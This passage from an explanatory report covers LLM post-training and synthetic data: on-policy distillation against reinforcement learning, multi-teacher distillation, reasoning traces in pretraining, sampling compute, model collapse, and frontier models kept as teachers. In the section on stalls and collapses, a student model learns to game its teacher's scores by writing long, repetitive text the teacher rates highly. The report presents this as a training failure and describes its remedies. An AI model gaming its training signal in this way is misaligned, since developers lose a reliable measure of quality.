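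To measure the second phase, Qwen took an 8B student that had finished the first phase and trained it further in two ways, using only math and coding questions. The figures in brackets are pass@64 scores.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on teachers' text | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
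| Or on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Qwen does not break down the hours, so it is unclear whether they include the teacher's scoring. They exclude the teacher's own training, in which reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-235B from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024. The student benefited from that training, much as DeepSeek's 32B student benefited from R1's. The comparison also depends on how well Qwen tuned the student's reinforcement learning run, and DeepSeek's experiment had the same weakness.

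Qwen cites the pass@64 figures as evidence that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. Each exam has thirty problems, so the improvement is one extra problem per exam, which is too little to support the claim.

Qwen kept the two-phase recipe for the small models in its next image-and-text family, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

### What the saving depends on

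Lu repeated the experiment with public data at Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3 brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, then raised it to 70%. Lu extrapolated from the earlier part of the fine-tuning curve that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on traces alone would have taken about two million prompts in total.

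Lu reports a 9- to 30-fold reduction in compute, depending on which computation is counted. The last two rows of this table include the first 400,000 prompts, which Lu excludes from the ratios because both routes need them.

| What counts | More traces, FLOP | On-policy, FLOP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going from 60% to 70%, traces already exist | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 9× |
| The same, treating the teacher's scoring as free | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 18× |
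| The same step, but a teacher must write the traces | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 30× |
| Going from the base model to 70%, traces already exist | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.4× |
| The same, but a teacher must write the traces | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 4.4× |

The second row is Lu's estimate for GPU hours. The teacher's scoring accounts for half of the on-policy operations, but it takes little time because the teacher processes finished text in parallel. Lu also counted the teacher as a 32B model, but the teacher used was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. This teacher was the same size as the student, and Qwen had already distilled it.

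For a developer starting from a base model, a saving of around four times is more realistic, though that estimate is still based on an extrapolated curve and one benchmark.

### One reward or thousands of scores

Lu explains the efficiency in terms of information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt, and averages about 0.29 bits if the student succeeds 5% of the time. But a teacher supplies a number for every token, even in a failed attempt.

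The advantage is smaller than the token count suggests, because most of the scores give the student little information. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Starts before RL* that an 8B student and its 32B teacher preferred the same next token at about 94% of positions after distillation, so a few thousand scores may contain only a few useful corrections.

In a more direct test, Lu also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the same base. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Lu estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, because it also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches. The student and teacher started from the same weights, so the denser feedback probably explains most of the difference.

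In another run, the student made 5,120 attempts at a single problem and still roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. With an ordinary reward, it would probably have memorised the answer.

Lu's interpretation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation teaches the student the strategy that the search found. This saves compute for each new student, but the search still has to be run once.

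### Does either method add ability?

Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, sometimes more than a thousand. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened across mathematics, coding and problems with images. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one run, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

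With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the traces for the hardest problems. Of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one trace with valid reasoning, so the model could solve them by reasoning, though it rarely did.

DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, by contrast, beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns and that current reinforcement learning does not. But the comparison is uneven, because the distilled student learned from 800,000 examples, mostly written by a far larger model, while many of the reinforcement learning runs used only grade-school and competition problems from two standard collections.

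Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training would change the result. The best evidence that it can is the programming experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe*, where the gain would not have appeared in a shorter run. But Zhu and Han's model stopped improving on its unsolved problems early in a long run, so longer training does not guarantee new ability.

The case for distillation has also become less clear. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B student with each of two teachers and drew 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems. Where only the trained student had succeeded, they gave the original student 768 more attempts and checked the solutions by hand, after which no problem remained that only the trained student could solve. The original solved 73 problems at least once and the trained versions solved 65 and 63, though only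 the original got extra attempts, which favors it in that count. On problems the original could already solve, the average success rate rose by 22.6 and 14.7 points.

Coding results in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) show the opposite. On LiveCodeBench, distillation raised one student's pass@1 only from 26.0% to 27.9%, but raised its pass@128 from 44.8% to 54.1%.

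The choice of teacher could account for the disagreement. Both of Cui and colleagues' teachers came from reinforcement learning on the same model that served as the student. If that training mostly increased the frequency of solutions the student could already produce, the teachers had few new ones to pass on. In the coding experiment, the teacher's pass@128 was 67.0%, so it could solve many problems that the student could not. If this explanation is right, distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve only when the teacher's range is already wider.

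### Stalls and collapses

On-policy distillation usually improves a student quickly, but the gains then stop. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with reinforcement learning on competition problems. Scores under distillation soon levelled off and sometimes fell, especially when the teacher came from a different model family. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving. Drawing eight attempts per problem instead of one barely helped distillation.

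Other runs fail outright. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6B student learning logic puzzles from an 8B teacher improved at first, then collapsed midway through training and never recovered to the teacher's level.

Cui and colleagues found the cause of one such collapse. They used Qwen3-4B to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without fine-tuning the student first, and limited each attempt to about 8,000 tokens.

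| AIME 2024–2026 | Accuracy | Average tokens | Attempts cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss looked normal. The student had learned to write what the teacher scored highly, and the teacher gave high scores to long, repetitive text, even though it almost never generates such text itself. It may score repetition highly because repetition is easy to predict. After the same sentence has appeared five times, a model assigns a high probability to a sixth copy.

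Lu had called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. That is true, but this collapse shows that a teacher can assign high probability to bad text when the text before it is already bad. Even if a teacher writes well, its probabilities are not necessarily a reliable measure of quality for text it would never produce.

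Two remedies helped. Ignoring attempts that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by about 3 points. Fine-tuning the student on traces first gave the teacher better text to score. Qwen and Lu both started with this fine-tuning, which may be why neither reported a collapse.

### Adding rewards

A correctness reward can supply what the teacher's scores lack. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding the two training signals didn't prevent the late decline, but letting the teacher influence only the successful attempts gave better results. In those attempts, the tokens the teacher favoured got more of the credit, while failed attempts got the usual reinforcement learning penalty. A 4B Qwen student's average rose from 46.3% to 59.0%, about 3 points above on-policy distillation alone.

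Developers can also use the two methods one after the other. Dong and colleagues prepared the same 8B student in three ways and then trained each version with identical reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over eight text benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct traces | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

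Distillation alone raised the student's score by only half a point, but after reinforcement learning that student scored 7 points higher than one that had no preparation. Pass@64 would not have predicted this lead, since it was 80.0% after distillation and 80.4% without it. The student fine-tuned on traces had the highest score before reinforcement learning and the lowest afterwards.

Dong and colleagues suspect that the explanation is how widely the student spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They measured this spread as entropy at words typical of reasoning. It was 0.97 in the original student, 1.05 after on-policy distillation and only 0.24 after fine-tuning. When a student puts nearly all its probability on one token, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to try.

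In the same comparison on a model that also reads images, on-policy distillation had a much smaller final lead, 1.3 points over no preparation. The researchers also tried forward KL on this student's own attempts. It scored half a point below reverse KL before reinforcement learning and 1.9 points above it afterwards. A developer who picks a distillation method by its immediate score can therefore end up with a lower score after reinforcement learning.

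### Several specialists, one student

By 2026, large developers were using on-policy distillation to combine specialist models as well as to make small ones. Reinforcement learning in one field tends to erode skills in another, so a developer trains a separate specialist for each field and then uses them all to teach a single student. The student attempts a problem, and the specialist for that field scores the attempt. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use this method. According to Hugging Face, the specialists are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model.

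The name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation or MOPD, comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active. A selection of its results:

| | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
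| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched its specialists in mathematics and coding but gained only a third of the search specialist's advantage, and its creative writing got worse. By default, Xiaomi adds a correctness reward to the teacher's score for each token, so the student's small leads over its teachers may come from that reward.

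*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with its alternatives on a 30B Qwen model, with one specialist each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table gives the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over the three fields.

| Method | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher distillation | 94% |
| One reinforcement learning run on all three fields | 88% |
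| Adding up the weight changes of the specialists | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' traces | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning in one field after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

The lead over the single mixed run is narrow. More than half of it comes from software engineering, where the scores were 50.4% and 48.8%, a difference of eight problems out of 500. The mixed run did better on AIME 2025. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also cites a study in which fine-tuning on the specialists' traces, when well tuned, matched the method, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains.

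Ma and colleagues found a clearer difference in speed. The student matched its specialists in instruction following and software engineering after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per field, while the mixed run needed 150,000 to 180,000. The student's count excludes the reinforcement learning used to create the specialists. For a large company, the practical appeal may be organisational, because separate teams can train specialists at the same time and one failed run doesn't affect the others.

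An earlier version of the student can also serve as the teacher. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3-8B then brought instruction following back up to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%. Hugging Face reports that GLM-5's developers do the same after their reinforcement learning stages to recover skills that weakened during those stages.

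### Where the sampling can run

A developer can collect a fixed teacher's traces in advance, but in on-policy distillation each batch of attempts should come from the latest student. The sampling machines therefore need new weights after every update. For Lu's 8B student, each transfer is 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 2.4 TB over 150 steps for each sampling site, which a fast link could carry. A model the size of MiMo-V2-Flash would need over 600 GB per transfer. This makes it harder to use serving machines in another building, or chips that are good at decoding but poor at training, than it was for DeepSeek's dataset.

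Some features of the method make this easier than in reinforcement learning. It takes far fewer steps, it doesn't need a group of attempts at each problem, and the teacher can score an unfinished attempt, so the slowest attempt doesn't have to hold up the batch. Developers also tolerate some delay and mismatch between sampling and training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous system, in which sampling and training run without waiting for each other. Xiaomi's training program discards tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling software and the training software.

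The teacher is easier to move because its weights never change. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service that scored attempts as soon as the student finished them, which added almost nothing to the training time. Reading finished text makes good use of a chip's arithmetic capacity and depends less on fast memory than decoding does, so the ideal hardware for the teacher is nearly the opposite of the ideal hardware for decoding.

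The amount of data a teacher must send back limits how far it can be from the student. If it scores only the tokens that the student wrote, a 10,000-token attempt needs 10,000 numbers. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose four teachers supply probabilities for their 32 most likely tokens at each position, which comes to 320,000 probabilities for the same attempt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using full distributions from more than ten teachers because full distributions give steadier updates. For a Qwen model, a full distribution takes about 150 million numbers per 1,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL*. At two bytes per number, the 10,000-token attempt would take about 3 GB. Solar Open 2's developers also use full distributions, from twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each. These teachers don't all fit on the accelerators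 at once, so the system keeps copies in ordinary memory and loads each one when needed.

Most of the inference in Lu's recipe could still run anywhere. By Lu's estimate, generating the traces for the first 400,000 prompts took 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about five times as much as the on-policy stage, including its training. Those traces came from a fixed teacher, so idle serving machines could have generated them.

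## Reasoning traces added to pretraining data

DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain 4.3 billion tokens, and OpenThoughts3 contains about 14 billion. Pretraining uses trillions, so a developer who wants even a tenth of the pretraining data to be generated text must sample far more tokens than fine-tuning requires. If reasoning traces help in pretraining, sampling could become one of the largest uses of a developer's compute.

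The generated text in pretraining is mostly web pages that a model has rephrased, for instance as questions and answers. Rephrasing makes the same facts easier to learn, whereas a reasoning trace adds steps that the source left out. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, gives the example of a document that states only that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. To predict "890", a model has to memorise it or do the algebra in a single step. A reasoning model that read the document wrote out the algebra in 1,054 tokens. Dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and the largest possible n is 890.

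### Explanations attached to ordinary documents

Wang and colleagues had an open model read documents of up to 2,000 tokens and write up to 8,000 tokens of an expert's thoughts about each one. They attached each trace to its document and trained on both in the usual way. They did not check the traces, and some contain mistakes, such as the claim that pigeons are flightless in a trace about the rediscovery of a rare pigeon.

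The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. One trained on documents with reasoning traces added, and the other on documents alone, about three times as many. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 350,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| 8B model, % correct | Plain documents | Documents with traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after pretraining | 19.2 | 50.1 |
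| MATH, after pretraining | 9.1 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, after fine-tuning | 33.8 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2024, after fine-tuning | 1.0 | 35.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, after fine-tuning | 27.7 | 45.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, after fine-tuning | 1.9 | 23.4 |

Fine-tuning on the same traces did not close the gap. But 100 billion tokens is very little pretraining for a model of this size. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on 15 trillion, and it scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 after Guha and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 traces. Plain pretraining can therefore lead to about the same score with 150 times as many tokens. The comparison also overstates the benefit of adding traces to the pretraining data, because this is still distillation at an earlier stage, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which generated those traces, was itself trained on more than ten trillion tokens.

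Models that have already had long pretraining gain less from added traces. Wang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on another 100 billion tokens of documents with traces (mid-training) before the same fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, a 3B Llama model scored 18.6%, compared with 5.8% without the extra stage. A 7B Qwen model improved less, from 50.5% to 57.5%, probably because its pretraining had included more reasoning text. Extra training alone doesn't explain the Llama result, because the model scored 5.0% with 40 billion tokens of plain documents and 11.7% with 40 billion tokens of documents and traces.

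Traces also help when good text is scarce. Another test limited the source documents to 10 billion tokens and training to 40 billion tokens. A model trained on the plain documents four times averaged 16.6% over five benchmarks, while one trained once on the documents with traces added averaged 32.6%. In a later project, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model inserts its reasoning at suitable points inside the document instead of at the end.

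### Reasoning data early or late

NVIDIA researchers tested the timing more directly. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four 8B models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One saw only web pages, mathematics and code. For the others, the researchers replaced a fifth of the tokens with questions and worked answers, from one of three sources:

- a broad NVIDIA collection of 336 billion tokens, mostly short answers of about 550 tokens, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated, according to *EngGPT2* (2026);
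- OpenThoughts3, with its much longer traces;
- both together.

They then fine-tuned all four models on OpenThoughts3. The table gives averages over four groups of tests, with harder tests after fine-tuning.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 55.0 | 37.3 |
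| Broad collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the first model's fine-tuning data did not let it catch up with any of the others. Akter and colleagues report that doubling added 7.4 points, but their starting score of 26.6 appears to be an average that includes runs on other, less effective fine-tuning sets. Compared with the run on OpenThoughts3 alone, the gain was 4.1 points. The test also does not rule out that the model could catch up with still more data. At OpenThoughts3's usual length, the doubled set comes to about 110 billion tokens, while the other models were trained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining and about 55 billion more in fine-tuning.

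The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to the strongest and weakest models. Afterward, the strongest averaged 56.7% over eight benchmarks and the weakest 37.9%. Their AIME 2024 scores were 45.2% and 12.3%. On the eight benchmarks, the strongest model's lead shrank from 20.8 points after fine-tuning to 18.7 after reinforcement learning, although Akter and colleagues write that it grew at every stage. The reinforcement learning was brief and hardly changed either average. Answer format may explain part of the lead. After fine-tuning, the weakest model scored 15.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to produce a valid answer.

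In pretraining, the broad collection helped far more than OpenThoughts3. In fine-tuning, OpenThoughts3 worked better. The three models pretrained on reasoning data averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on it, compared with 31.5% after fine-tuning on the broad collection. Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs diversity and fine-tuning needs quality. Repetition could also explain the pretraining result, since OpenThoughts3 is so small that the model must have trained on it about fourteen times to fill its share of the data. Length seems to matter in fine-tuning. Using only the longest answers in the broad collection, about 2% of it, raised one model's average from 32.8% to 42.7%.

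NVIDIA now uses this kind of data in its large models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion active parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens that include synthetic questions and answers. In a test on a related model, adding such data to the last 100 billion training tokens raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9% and barely changed mathematics scores. NVIDIA had generated the questions from the training portions of public benchmarks, so the model may partly have learned the test format.

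### Recipes with trillions of synthetic tokens

Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, on about 10 trillion tokens. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives a breakdown of those tokens.

| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic exercises, discussions and reasoning | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
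| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Generated text made up more than half of the training tokens, but Microsoft trained on the same text repeatedly, so it only had to generate 580 billion tokens (excluding code), about 6% of the number used in training. In smaller experiments, repeating the synthetic text twelve times worked better than repeating it four times and filling the rest of the training with new web pages.

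Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%) and MATH (80.4% to 74.6%). On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 3.0% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%. Phi-4's small size limits how many facts it can store, but the training data also matters. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13B model entirely on synthetic text, without web pages or direct rewrites of them. It scored 12 points higher than Phi-4's predecessor on a coding test and 15 points lower on trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the trivia gap was about 8 points. Rewritten pages keep facts that generated exercises mostly leave out.

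The largest documented recipe for synthetic pretraining data consists mainly of rephrasing. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its data supplier, DatologyAI, prepared 20 trillion tokens, including more than 8 trillion synthetic ones. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages, 1 trillion from similar work in other languages, and 0.8 trillion from rewriting and improving code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from this mix, so roughly 40% of its training data was synthetic.

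NVIDIA's reports are less specific about how much of the data is synthetic. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the tokens in the first three quarters of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining, but the report gives no total for synthetic data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 2.5 trillion new English tokens and also doesn't separate rephrased and translated pages from ordinary ones.

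### The inference bill

Dividing the formula for sampling compute by the one for training gives

sampling ÷ pretraining = (generator's active parameters × tokens generated) ÷ (3 × student's active parameters × tokens trained on).

If a model the same size as the student generates a fifth of the pretraining text and the student trains on it once, generating that portion takes about 7% as many operations as pretraining. Using a larger generator raises this percentage, and training on the same text repeatedly lowers it.

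| Model | Tokens generated | Generator's active parameters | Sampling FLOP | Pretraining FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 8B test | 67 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 33% |
| NVIDIA's 8B test | 336 billion | 37 billion (assumed) | 2.5 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²² | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 580 billion | 100 billion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 14% |
| Trinity Large, small generator | 8.3 trillion | 1.7 billion (assumed) | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
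| Trinity Large, large generator | 8.3 trillion | 70 billion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 88% |

The first row includes reading the 33 billion tokens of documents. The other rows leave out prompts, rejected text and intermediate drafts, so their estimates are too low. The estimate for NVIDIA's test assumes DeepSeek-V3 was the only generator. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so 100 billion parameters is a round guess.

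Sampling takes a larger share of GPU hours than of operations. Wang and colleagues report using about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips to generate enough data for 100 billion training tokens. Training took a week on 32 of AMD's faster MI300 chips, and would take roughly 10,700 hours on A100s running at 40% of peak speed. Generating the data therefore took nearly twice as many GPU hours as training would on the same chips, with a third as many operations.

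Wang and colleagues estimate that a model trained with traces needs a third as many training tokens to reach the same score before fine-tuning. This cuts total operations by more than half, even including those used to generate the traces, but it saves almost no A100 time, with about 31,000 hours needed instead of 32,000. The traces become worthwhile when several models train on them, when they are generated on machines that would otherwise sit idle, or when the developer cares more about scores after fine-tuning, where the traces gave a much larger advantage.

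The size of the model that wrote Trinity's synthetic text is the largest unknown in estimating how much compute the text took to generate. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the compute used to generate several datasets. Their own FinePhrase, written by a 1.7B model, took 14,700 H100 hours for 486 billion tokens. The earlier REWIRE, written by a 70B model, took about 352,000 hours for 400 billion. Trinity's synthetic text would have taken 250,000 H100 hours at FinePhrase's speed, or 7.3 million at REWIRE's.

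Pretraining Trinity Large took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to an interview with Arcee's technology chief in VentureBeat. That is 1.6 million chip-hours, or about 3.2 million on H100s, which run at roughly half the speed. Generation would therefore have needed between 8% and 230% as many H100 hours as pretraining. DatologyAI says its clusters peaked at 2,048 H100s, but it doesn't give the total hours or name the generator. That many chips could have done the work in five days at the faster speed or five months at the slower one.

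A small generator is probably enough for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues had Google's Gemma models of several sizes turn web pages into mathematics problems, then trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters on an equal mix of these problems and ordinary web text. The students averaged 15.3 out of 100 over twelve benchmarks with a 1B generator and 14.8 with a 27B generator. A 270M generator was clearly too small. The pattern was similar for students of up to 6.2 billion parameters.

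Explanations of existing text may not need a large generator either. When Wang and colleagues replaced their 7B trace generator with a 1.5B one, the 3B Llama student's AIME 2024 score rose from 11.7% to 17.7%. Explaining an answer already in the text is easier than finding it. The generator still has to be able to solve new problems that have no known answer, so the compute used for those is harder to reduce.

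Machines built for serving models could do all of this sampling, as with any fixed teacher. DatologyAI generated Trinity's data with vLLM, an open-source serving program, on clusters with various types of GPU.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can cause model collapse. When each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, the models gradually forget the original data, and their text becomes uniform and often meaningless. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) credits this finding to a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues.

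When each generation of models is trained on the previous one's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words, and a simple model estimates word frequencies from a thousand-word sample. The sample has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the word. If it does, the model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it from the model's output.

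Letting real and synthetic data accumulate can prevent collapse, according to work cited in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on a data-generation tool. Linear regression, which fits a line to noisy points, shows why. If each generation trains only on the newest output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If all earlier data stays in the pool, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it is added, and it adds 1/i² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below 1.65 times that of the first generation, however many generations follow.

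Another remedy is to check the samples, as rejection sampling does. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) presents verification as a way to get early improvement and long-term stability. Consistent with this, a code model in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* kept improving when it was trained on its own samples filtered by a strict test.

Some theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. It also cites an objection that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures. The definition matters because Phi-4 beat its predecessor on most tests even though generated text made up over half of its training. These proofs concern how closely a model matches the original data, and a developer may accept a worse match in exchange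 for better reasoning. The trivia losses in Microsoft's experiments are a real drawback of doing so.

In the largest experiment so far, the harm from synthetic text depended on its type. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, using over 100,000 GPU hours, for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). One round of training on rephrased web text did not necessarily make models worse at predicting real text. The generated text had a narrower range of word sequences, but its benefits could outweigh that loss when it was suitably mixed with natural text. Textbook-style synthetic text often did make models worse, even when most of the mix was natural text, and these results resembled the predictions of collapse theory.

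Niklaus and colleagues also found that real text remains useful. They tested mixes with 10% to 90% synthetic text. All of them beat the best web-only dataset, and those with 60% to 80% synthetic text scored highest. For each of their four formats, training on synthetic text alone was worse than training on an equal mix of synthetic and web text. The difference was large for tutorials (12.3 against 14.3) and tiny for mathematics problems (15.2 against 15.3). The web text mostly added everyday language and common sense.

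Uniform output can harm student models within a single round. When Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen3 write 10,000 mathematics problems, 7,619 began with the word "Problem". The small model behind FinePhrase used 1,897 different openings, and students trained on its output performed better, although only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample contained a complete solution.

Both studies cover one round of generation, but the industry has already gone through several. Large Qwen3 models wrote text for smaller ones, and a Qwen3 model then wrote questions for NVIDIA's pretraining data. Each round also added human text and often used filtering, so these rounds are much closer to the remedies than to the 2024 experiment. No published test on this scale has followed the process through several generations of models.

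## Large models kept as teachers inside frontier laboratories

DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI name the models that wrote most of their reasoning traces. The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. One theory is that these companies use their best models mainly to produce data for the next ones, and sell smaller models trained on that data. Company documents confirm that earlier models help train later ones, but not that this is the main use of the strongest models or that companies keep those models private for this purpose.

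### The bootstrapping argument

A detailed version of the theory dates from January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. On this account, the main purpose of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. Every problem o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. If o1 finds the answer only after many failed attempts, the developer can remove those and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model then goes straight to answers its predecessor had to search for, and can use its own search for harder problems.

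The precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Its neural network played better when it could search through possible moves than when it chose a move without searching. DeepMind trained the network to predict the move the search would choose. This made the network stronger without search, which in turn made the next search stronger. Searching longer with the same network would have quickly reached diminishing returns.

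If language models work the same way, nearly all the computation in a large data centre will go to rollouts (sampled attempts at problems), because fine-tuning on the results takes little compute by comparison. The best model may also be worth more as a teacher than as a product. A company can use it to generate training data instead of selling its slow and expensive answers, then distil that data into a smaller model to sell, and customers might never see the larger model.

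The share of compute used for rollouts depends on how many of them pass the check. By the 2N and 6N rules, a model that trains once on its own traces uses over 90% of its operations for sampling only if fewer than about one trace in 27 passes. Such a low pass rate is plausible for problems at the edge of a model's ability, but DeepSeek's teacher probably got more than half of its attempts right. The claim that rollouts dominate is better supported when compute is measured in GPU hours, since sampling took longer than fine-tuning for DeepSeek's 32B student too.

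Removing mistaken steps from reasoning traces has worked less well. In the OpenThoughts experiments, a student trained on traces without their self-corrections scored lower than it had before training. In *Compress-Distill*, students trained on full traces did better than those trained on shortened ones in every configuration.

A more basic objection is that few tasks outside mathematics and code have a result as clear as a win in Go, and even in those fields a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. Requiring formal proofs that a computer can verify would catch those errors. But if only one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer, a stricter test might leave nothing to train on. A developer could start with a loose check and tighten it later, much as *RL Grokking Recipe* used partial credit before switching to an all-or-nothing reward.

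The argument also came with the reservation that this kind of training might produce one large jump in mathematics and coding but little further improvement, unless the skill carried over to very different tasks.

### What developers have disclosed

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives the clearest public description of a very large model used as a teacher. It introduces Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture of experts with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. While still training Behemoth, Meta used it to teach Llama 4 Maverick, a released model with 17 billion active parameters. Maverick learned from both the actual next token in each text and Behemoth's probabilities, and the weight given to each changed during training.

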